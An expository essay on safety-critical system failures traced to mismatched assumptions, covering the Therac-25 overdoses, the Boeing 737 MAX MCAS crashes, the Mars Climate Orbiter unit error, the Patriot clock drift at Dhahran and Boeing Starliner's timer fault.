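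The Therac-20's clean record was therefore evidence about its software and interlocks working together, not about whether the software would be safe alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software sets up the beam wrongly once in 10,000 treatments and that the interlocks miss one such error in 1,000. An overdose would then occur once in 10 million treatments. A hospital group that gave 100,000 treatments would almost certainly see no overdoses, just as it would with perfect software, but without the interlocks it could expect ten.

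In assume-guarantee terms, the reused routines depended on the assumption that other equipment would block the beam if the routines set it up wrongly. This was true of the Therac-20, but no one seems to have written it down, and AECL made it false by redesigning the machine around the software. The number of overdoses on the Therac-20 could not show how often the interlocks had prevented one. Its blown fuses could have given some indication, because each fuse that blew after a setup error marked a fault that might have injured someone on a Therac-25.

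*Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) goes further, holding that people thought the Therac-20's software had no faults because the machine had caused no failures, and that nobody reported the interlock trips to the Therac-25's designers. This is plausible, but Leveson and Turner do not document anyone at AECL reasoning this way. Borger made the connection only in 1986, years after AECL designed the Therac-25, so a report of blown fuses would have helped only if somebody had investigated their cause.

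In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) compared simplified models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25. They represented each machine's terminal, beam and turntable as a set of states and permitted transitions. The safety rule was that an X-ray beam may fire only when the flattener is in place. Both models obeyed this rule when the simulated operator chose a mode, pressed "enter", waited for "beam ready" and fired. The researchers calculated which departures from this routine each model could tolerate. The Therac-20 tolerated everything the Therac-25 did and more, including a late change of mode. When the researchers changed the Therac-25's terminal to ignore the keyboard until the turntable was in place, the two models became equally robust.

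Checking the software against the expected routine would therefore not have caught the dangerous design. But the model does not reproduce the Tyler accidents exactly. In the model, the operator switches from electrons to X-rays and fires the beam before the turntable is in position, whereas in Tyler the turntable moved correctly but the beam settings were out of date. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) therefore overstates the match when it says that a similar model captures the exact race condition behind the real accidents.

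### The manufacturer's figures

In March 1983, AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. AECL left out any remaining programming errors, reasoning that testing on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units" had reduced them. It assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number.

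Suppose the second figure, 4 × 10⁻⁹, applies to each treatment. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, estimate that all Therac-25s together gave roughly 100,000 treatments, though they had to guess the workload. The expected number of wrong-mode errors would then be 4 × 10⁻⁹ × 100,000 = 0.0004, or a 1 in 2,500 chance of even one. The two Tyler overdoses were errors of this kind. AECL's number covered only hardware faults and random disturbances, so the overdoses do not disprove it, but they show how little it had to do with the actual danger.

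After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but they suspected one of the switches that indicated the turntable's position. They found that a single faulty switch could give the computer an ambiguous reading, so they changed the design to tolerate one such fault and added a software check on whether the turntable was moving. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least "five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, although it acknowledged in its final report on the accident that it could not be sure of the cause.

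Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, guesses that AECL multiplied the failure probability of a switch, typically 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. The arithmetic is consistent with her guess. If one switch failure had been enough to cause an accident and the new design required two independent failures, the probability would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, a drop of exactly five orders of magnitude. Such a calculation leaves out software faults. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later thought that the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose. If so, the new switches did not address the cause.

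AECL's claimed improvement in safety also delayed the discovery of the real problem. AECL modified the Yakima machine in September 1985, and it overdosed a patient there in December. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the new safety devices and the claimed improvement had kept staff from believing it was an overdose. The hospital wrote to AECL, which answered in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury. The first Tyler accident happened less than a month later.

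### Restoring independent protection

In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install it at the time. If it had been wired to cut off the beam, the device would probably have prevented the 1987 Yakima accident, because the turntable was in the field-light position. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position and only the beam settings were wrong. That mismatch required a device that compared the turntable's position with the beam settings or shut the machine down when the radiation was too intense.

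Some users did not wait for AECL. The Vancouver clinic added an interlock of its own, which AECL called redundant. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. The final plan of July 1987 corrected the known software faults and also added independent hardware:

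- a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation
- a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position
- an interlock that required the target and flattener to be in place for X-rays

An outside consultant later inspected the code and found no faulty paths in the routines for scanning and energy selection. But the code was too complex to give much confidence in those routines, so AECL added independent interlocks there too.

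### How far the evidence goes

Reuse was only one of several causes. Leveson and Turner also blame poor management, weak software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and AECL's failure to follow up reports. In June 1985, the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers told him this was impossible. After the first Tyler accident, Hager said, AECL told him it knew of no earlier overdoses, although it had already investigated the accident in Hamilton and corresponded with the hospital in Yakima. A proper inquiry in 1985 could have prevented later injuries even if the code had stayed the same and the interlocks had still been missing.

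Leveson notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents. There is therefore much less evidence than for Ariane 5. The lawyers in one lawsuit tried to question the programmer, but the parties settled first. AECL's internal reasons for leaving out the interlocks must largely be inferred, and the causes of three of the six overdoses remain unknown. The counter fault shows what can happen when a dangerous machine relies on software alone, but there is no evidence that the counter came from an earlier machine. Only the two Tyler accidents have been traced to a fault that interlocks had made harmless on the Therac-20.

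### Leveson's view thirty years later

In her 2017 retrospective, Leveson found that engineers still replaced hardware backups with software, or kept the backups but let software control them. She called overconfidence in reuse "still rampant" and objected to government standards that treat reused software as safer. She also wrote that the Therac-25 reused much of the Therac-20's software, but the 1993 article supports only a weaker claim, that both programs grew out of the Therac-6's and that AECL borrowed some Therac-20 routines.

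Her sharpest criticism was of calculated probabilities. She wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in thirty years, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. This is a serious charge against the way companies use such assessments, but it is not evidence of how often they are wrong, because accident reports leave out the systems that never had an accident.

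As an alternative, Leveson pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. The Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before it created the programme in 1963, and had not lost a SUBSAFE submarine in the 54 years since. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from excluding probabilities, because other aspects of submarine design and operation also changed. Still, AECL could not have claimed a 100,000-fold improvement under SUBSAFE's rule, because it had never confirmed that a switch caused the accident.

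## An expected human response that did not come: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false sensor reading led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, but expected pilots to notice and correct the movement within seconds. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS before the first crash.

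### Why Boeing added MCAS

Pilots raise or lower the nose of a 737 with surfaces on the tail. They move the elevators by pulling or pushing the control column. The larger surface in front of the elevators, the horizontal stabiliser, also pivots, and pilots adjust it so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. This adjustment is called *trim*. Switches on the control wheels run an electric trim motor, and large trim wheels beside the pilots spin whenever the stabiliser moves. Pilots can disconnect the motor with two cutout switches and turn the trim wheels by hand.

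The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they tend to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, is already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on flight 610, gives two reasons for MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the control column to become lighter to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

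As delivered, MCAS worked like this:

1. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps, the wing panels used for take-off and landing, fully retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. Which one depended on which of two flight control computers was in charge of that flight.
3. If the angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen.
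4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but doing so reset MCAS. If the angle still read high five seconds after they released the switches, it started again.

The reset logic depended on the assumption that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they trimmed back only part of the way, the next activation started from a worse position.

Boeing also had to disable an older protection. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing suppressed this cutout whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the stabiliser from moving.

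### How MCAS grew during development

Boeing had used an earlier MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker, where the system compared two angle-of-attack sensors. The first version for the MAX was meant for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the load factor (the g-force felt in such a turn) and the angle of attack were high, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not have triggered it in ordinary flight. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

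In March 2016, Boeing decided to also use MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. An aircraft can stall at low speed without any extra g-force, so Boeing dropped the load-factor condition. Moving the stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees per activation. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its central position, so two uncorrected activations could take it to its stop.

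The larger limit made the pilots' speed of response more important. According to KNKT, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, the original version would have finished after about 2.2 seconds (0.6 / 0.27). The stabiliser would have ended up in the same place whether the pilot reacted after three seconds or ten, although a slow pilot would have had a faster and steeper descent to correct. The revised version could run for about 9.3 seconds (2.5 / 0.27), and each second of delay during that time made the aircraft harder to hold. This duration agrees with the nine- and ten-second movements that flight recorders captured on the accident flights.

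Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after the change but did not update every document that depended on it, including the safety assessment for the stabiliser. Boeing told flight-test staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the expansion, but the Indonesian investigators thought that the FAA's flight-control specialists might not have known about it.

Also in March 2016, Boeing began proposing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the 737 NG. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered a malfunction. The FAA accepted this. In their discussions, Boeing and the FAA did not consider a failure like the one on flight 610.

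### How a hazard class is assigned

An aircraft manufacturer starts its safety analysis with a *functional hazard assessment*. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or acted wrongly, and they classify the failure by the severity of its effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how closely engineers must examine its causes. The probabilities below are those KNKT applied to MCAS.

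| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Detailed failure analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins or higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | Not required |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew may be unable to perform tasks accurately | 1 in 10 million | Required |
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Required |

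Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard. That classification did not require a second sensor or a detailed analysis, which would have included fault trees and a study that traces the effects of each part's failure. KNKT thought that this study could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor.

Whether one angle-of-attack sensor was enough depended on the hazard class. Boeing had recorded 25 false stall warnings during or soon after take-off on 737s, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, which is a hundredth of the rate allowed for a major hazard, close to the limit for a hazardous one, and about 100 times the limit for a catastrophic one. KNKT calculated a higher rate for the MAX, one failure per million hours of sensor use, but based it on a single failure.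 At either rate, one sensor was good enough only if pilots could reliably keep a false activation from becoming a catastrophe.

### Four assumptions about pilots

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) identifies four assumptions in Boeing's assessment:

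- Pilots will readily recognise an unwanted input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will immediately relieve any increased force on the controls by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

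Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance, so the problem was not confined to one company or aircraft. But the guidance let manufacturers assume that crews would respond correctly partly because manufacturers also had to show that their warnings and controls were designed to minimise crew errors.

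Boeing relied on the procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, in which the trim motor keeps running without a command. Pilots following it hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot, move the cutout switches and trim by hand. MCAS looked different from a typical runaway because it stopped by itself after a few seconds, stopped when pilots used their trim switches, and did nothing for five seconds after they let go. An older function, the Speed Trim System, also moved the stabiliser automatically in normal flight, so a pilot who saw the trim wheel turning could take it for routine operation.

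### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a motion simulator in 2012 and reassessed the hazards after the 2016 change. In the tests, engineers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. They recovered using the column alone, with electric trim available to relieve the force.

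Besides activating MCAS, a bad angle-of-attack sensor sets off the *stick shaker*, a motor that noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The aircraft's computers also use the angle to correct their speed and altitude readings, so the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree, and the messages IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE appear. According to the NTSB, the tests included none of these other effects because Boeing wanted to study the response to MCAS activation, whatever had caused it.

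The tests could therefore show that pilots were able to correct a moving stabiliser when nothing else seemed wrong, but not whether they would recognise it as the urgent problem while the column shook and the instruments contradicted one another. The Ariane 5 simulations had a similar gap because they used a model in place of the real navigation unit.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that flight crews would trim out each movement before the next. This reasoning was circular because it used the assumption about crews to dismiss the situation most likely to prove that assumption wrong.

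KNKT's report contradicts itself on whether Boeing tested the larger movement. One passage states that pilots experienced the maximum low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor, but the findings state that no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees. No one disputes that the other alarms were absent from the simulator tests.

### The assumed four seconds

Boeing assumed pilots would take one second to recognise a failure and three more to respond, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. KNKT says Boeing followed FAA guidance under which the crew would respond within three seconds.

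The guidance for automatic flight systems that KNKT quotes is more cautious and sets minimum delays. Recognition should not normally take less than one second, and in a climb or cruise, recovery should not begin until at least three seconds after recognition. These delays stop a test pilot who knows what is coming from reacting unrealistically fast, but they do not show that an airline pilot will respond within four seconds.

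Boeing had some evidence to the contrary. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The test showed that a slow response could make the hazard two classes more severe than Boeing had rated it, although one test could not show how often airline pilots would respond that slowly.

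How quickly the Lion Air pilots responded depends on what counts as a response. On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but MCAS ran for 10 seconds before he used electric trim. At the second activation, he used trim after eight seconds. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew pulled back within two or three seconds but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach the cutout switches. KNKT explains that the pilots were reacting to the force on the column and did not know about MCAS. If pulling back counts as a response, both crews responded within the time Boeing had assumed, but pulling back did not stop MCAS.

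### The three flights

Crews encountered the malfunction on three flights. The counts come from the flight recorders.

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | Automatic nose-down commands | Pilots' electric nose-up inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | 21° | 12 before the crew first used the cutout switches | Repeated | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | 21° | At least 26 after the final flap retraction | At least 34 after the final flap retraction | All 189 aboard died |
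| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | 59° | 4, of which 3 moved the stabiliser | 4 | All 157 aboard died |

Lion Air 043 flew from Denpasar to Jakarta in the aircraft that crashed the next day. The captain knew that mechanics had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor. When the stick shaker started at take-off, he compared the instruments, concluded that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, warned him that the aircraft was diving. After the stabiliser had moved automatically three times, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain recognised a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. He later switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, and the stick shaker ran for about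 96 minutes.

In the maintenance log, the captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light. He did not mention the two most important facts, the stick shaker and his use of the cutout switches, so the mechanics and the next crew did not know about them.

**Lion Air 610** took off from Jakarta the next morning. MCAS used the faulty left sensor because powering up the aircraft always put the left computer in charge. Had the aircraft stayed powered up since its previous flight, control would have switched to the right computer, and MCAS would have used the healthy right sensor. The captain trimmed against each activation and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet while the first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed over control without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer's trim inputs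 were too short to undo the MCAS movements. The force on the column reached 103 pounds (about 47 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off.

Ethiopian 302 was a different test because crews had been warned by then. In November 2018, Boeing issued a bulletin describing the symptoms, and the FAA ordered airlines to add them to the flight manual. Pilots were to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser motor disconnected for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* points out that regulators ordered airlines to pass on instructions but did not require formal training.

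The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS movement and used them. But they had not fully trimmed the aircraft first, so they still had to pull hard to keep the nose up. According to the preliminary investigation, the crew tried manual trim and said it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, so the motor had probably been reconnected. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

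None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. That crew succeeded partly because it had an extra pilot and a captain who already suspected the sensor. Three flights are too few to establish how pilots in general would respond, but they show that the expected response was not dependable enough to justify classifying this failure as no worse than major.

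### Maintenance and the missing alert

KNKT concluded that the sensor on the two Lion Air flights gave wrong readings most likely because Xtra Aerospace, a company in Florida, had miscalibrated it during a repair in 2017. A switch in the wrong position on the company's test equipment could shift the readings, and the company had no written instructions for using the equipment. A check after installation in Denpasar should have caught the error. The mechanic said that the sensor had passed, but the photographs he supplied as evidence were of another aircraft.

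Boeing had intended every MAX to display the message AOA DISAGREE when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The display software that Boeing received showed this message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Only about 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mismatch in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

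The message alone would probably not have saved flight 610, since its checklist required no action from the crew. It might have been more useful to the mechanics in Jakarta. If it had appeared on flight 043, they could have looked at the sensor that their colleagues in Denpasar had just installed, instead of treating the symptoms as a problem with airspeed and altitude.

### Disputes over the causes

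KNKT listed nine contributing factors for flight 610 and deliberately did not rank them. Five concern the design, the certification and the information given to pilots. The other four are the faulty repair, the unverified installation check, the incomplete log entry and the crew's difficulty in managing the situation. The first officer needed almost four minutes to find the right checklist after the captain asked for its memorised steps, and his training records showed similar problems. The crew did not declare an emergency, and air traffic control gave them eight heading changes while they struggled with the controls.

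Official bodies disagree about whether relying on a single sensor broke the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that it contradicted an FAA requirement. KNKT found that the design met all certification requirements, given the incorrect assumptions about pilots. KNKT's reading better explains how the design passed, because the rules allowed a single sensor for a hazard classified as major, and the error was in the assessment that led to that classification. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The majority's staff wrote the final report, but its criticism of the engineering assumptions matches the accident investigators'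 findings.

Investigators disagreed more sharply about flight 302. The Ethiopian investigation concluded that, with no applicable procedure or appropriate training, the crew could not have recovered from the false MCAS input, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The NTSB argued, in comments quoted by Aviation Week, that "appropriate crew management of the event", using the procedures of the time, would have allowed recovery. France's investigators also called for more attention to the crew's performance, as AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports. When the Ethiopian authorities left the American comments out of their final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

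The NTSB also objected to two findings of fact. It had evidence that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the left sensor, but the Ethiopian report omitted this. It also called the finding that pilots lacked MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash. The second objection is fair, but sending a bulletin is not the same as training a crew to use it with several alarms going off.

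Neither side is disinterested, since Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state and the NTSB represented the country that designed and certified the aircraft. The NTSB's claim that recovery was possible is plausible for a crew that trimmed fully before using the cutout switches. But it does not justify the hazard class, which required crews to respond correctly almost every time. The NTSB itself wrote in its 2019 report that aircraft should be designed to limit the consequences of human error. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB statement that the report addressed the gap between the assumptions and the crews' experience and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

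### What changed

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movement among the safety issues in its review. Boeing describes a change to MCAS for each:

- MCAS activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
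- Pilots can always overcome its maximum movement with the control column.

These changes mostly remove the need for a quick diagnosis. If one sensor fails, MCAS should stay off, and if it does activate wrongly, pilots can keep control by pulling back on the control column. A sensor fault now leaves pilots without MCAS near a stall, but this is much less urgent than a stabiliser that keeps moving. Boeing also revised its manuals and training, and the FAA required MAX pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had aimed to avoid with the original design.

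The redesign dealt with one function on one aircraft, whereas the NTSB was concerned that other aircraft relied on the same assumptions. Its seven recommendations asked the FAA to:

1. make Boeing reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response to unwanted control inputs, taking every possible alert into account, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed
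2. require the same for all other large passenger and cargo aircraft with US certification
3. notify regulators in other countries
4. develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures
5. write those methods into its regulations and guidance
6. develop standards for cockpit tools that help pilots see which of several alerts matters most
7. require such tools on large aircraft

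The fourth recommendation concerned a problem that a joint study by the FAA and the industry had identified in 2002. The study had found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and had called the existing qualitative methods unsatisfactory. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019 but that certification did not require them.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes consider realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers would also have to update these assessments after later changes and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. The update requirement is especially relevant to MCAS, whose most dangerous features came from a late change that some safety documents never included.

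The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* rule, which took effect in September 2024, made the criteria for these assessments more uniform across aircraft systems. Under the rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition. The rule applies to new applications for certification, so it did not automatically reopen the assessments of aircraft already in service. This requirement also would not have ruled out the original MCAS as long as Boeing and the FAA classified a false activation as major rather than catastrophic. Manufacturers still have to predict how pilots will respond to a hazard to decide whether it is catastrophic.

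## Units, running time and configuration: five mismatches between systems

Boeing's mistake about the 737 MAX concerned human behaviour, which is hard to predict. Five other failures came from mistakes about facts that somebody could have looked up or measured beforehand: a unit, a running time, a clock setting, the height of a crater rim and the length of a list. One of these failures contributed to 28 deaths. The others destroyed two spacecraft, prevented a planned docking in orbit and crashed an unknown number of computers.

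### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to observe Martian weather. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and ran it from Denver, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its path. The orbiter turned itself with flywheels, and small thrusters fired from time to time to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the *impulse* of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. They assumed the values were in newton-seconds, as the interface specification required, but the program wrote them in pound-force seconds.

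One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons. A firing that delivered 10 newton-seconds therefore appeared in the file as 2.25, and the navigation software read it as 2.25 newton-seconds. The firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators expected, because the spacecraft's solar panel was on one side and sunlight kept twisting the craft. Engineers had dropped a planned daily flip that would have cancelled this effect, and they had not told the navigators.

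The navigators aimed for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The true altitude, recalculated later with the right units, was 57 km, and the orbiter could not survive below 80 km. Controllers permanently lost its signal on 23 September 1999.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains why nine months of flight did not expose the error. For the first four months the file had formatting faults, so the navigators estimated the thrusters' pushes themselves. Within a week of starting to use the file in April, they saw that something was wrong. But they could measure speed only along the line between the craft and the Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line. They discussed the discrepancies by email but did not file formal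 problem reports. Meanwhile, the orbiter's computer was calculating the velocity changes in the correct units and sending them to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch, apparently because they assumed the orbiter closely resembled an earlier craft, Mars Global Surveyor.

The Board advised the Mars Polar Lander team, whose spacecraft was weeks from landing. It recommended checking units throughout the project, auditing all data that passed between the two teams against the specification, and comparing the main navigation method with others. It also asked that the users of ground software sign off on it.

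The Board named the wrong units as the only root cause because NASA's procedures define a root cause as the first controllable step in the chain of events. In an early statement, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA instead blamed "the failure of NASA's systems engineering" and the checks that should have found the error. That diagnosis is more useful, because the specification named the right unit and nobody tested the program against it. On Flight 501, by contrast, nobody had told the integrator about the limit.

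### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. Its designers expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph (2,400 km/h), and to spend only a few hours at each site to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army kept Patriots in fixed positions and left them running for days to defend against Scud missiles, which flew at about 3,750 mph (6,000 km/h). On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

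GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the system's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer had to convert into seconds. In binary, one tenth has no exact value:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut this number short. Cutting it after 23 binary places reproduces the errors that GAO published:

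- The stored value is 838,860 / 8,388,608, which is about 0.0000000954 too small.
- In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- The calculated time is therefore short by 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds.

After detecting a missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where it would be next and examined only a small region of the sky there, called the *range gate*. The error of a third of a second moved the gate away from the missile. According to Army officials, the system lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%.

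| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (about 50%) |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in GAO's account imply a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, but 3,750 mph is 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still about four times the limit. GAO also does not explain why the error did not cancel out. If the computer had converted the times of two radar readings in the same way and subtracted one from the other, almost all of the error would have disappeared, so it must have affected one side of the calculation more than the other.

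The flaw hardly mattered in the use the designers had in mind. After four hours, the gate would have been about 9 metres off for an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph.

The Army had two weeks' warning. Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders did not attach external ones because they feared these would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office received their data, which showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials thought the Israelis' use of the system was unusual. They corrected the software within days but did not work out when the system would stop tracking, although simple proportion puts a 50% shift at 20 hours (8 × 50 / 20). On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose targets. The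 corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Switching the system off and on took at most 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A crew could have followed a warning to do this every eight hours. GAO had been asked to establish the facts and made no recommendations, but it reported that the Army had since run an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times.

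### Boeing's Starliner, 2019

Boeing developed the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. It made its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019 on an Atlas V rocket built by United Launch Alliance (ULA). A mission timer controlled when the capsule carried out each manoeuvre, and the capsule set this timer from the rocket's clock. Boeing's software depended on that clock being right when the capsule read it. But as NASA explained in March 2020, the rocket sets the correct time only during the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, and Starliner had read the clock earlier.

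It had done so nearly 11 hours before launch, according to a NASA statement reprinted in Orbiter.ch Space News' *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), the capsule should have fired its engines 31 minutes into the flight to reach a stable orbit. It didn't fire them because its timer showed that this moment had passed many hours earlier. Radio trouble delayed controllers from commanding the burn from the ground, and by the time they did, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

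Boeing had tested the capsule's computers together with the rocket's. It sent units loaded with the flight software to ULA in Denver, Aerospace America reported, but the joint simulation ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that running the simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error. Boeing tested the rest of the mission in separate pieces because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. When a test starts partway through a flight, engineers have to set the timer themselves, and if they set it correctly, the test cannot show that the real capsule's timer will be wrong at that point.

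The missed burn led engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit, and they found a second mismatch. The service module, which carries the engines, separates from the crew capsule before re-entry and then steers itself away. Its propulsion controller, based on a design from another programme, had the wrong map of thrusters for this stage and could have driven the module back into the capsule. The real controller had been away at engine tests, so Boeing had tested the sequence with a simulated one, which also had the wrong map. Engineers uploaded a correction before the capsule returned to Earth.

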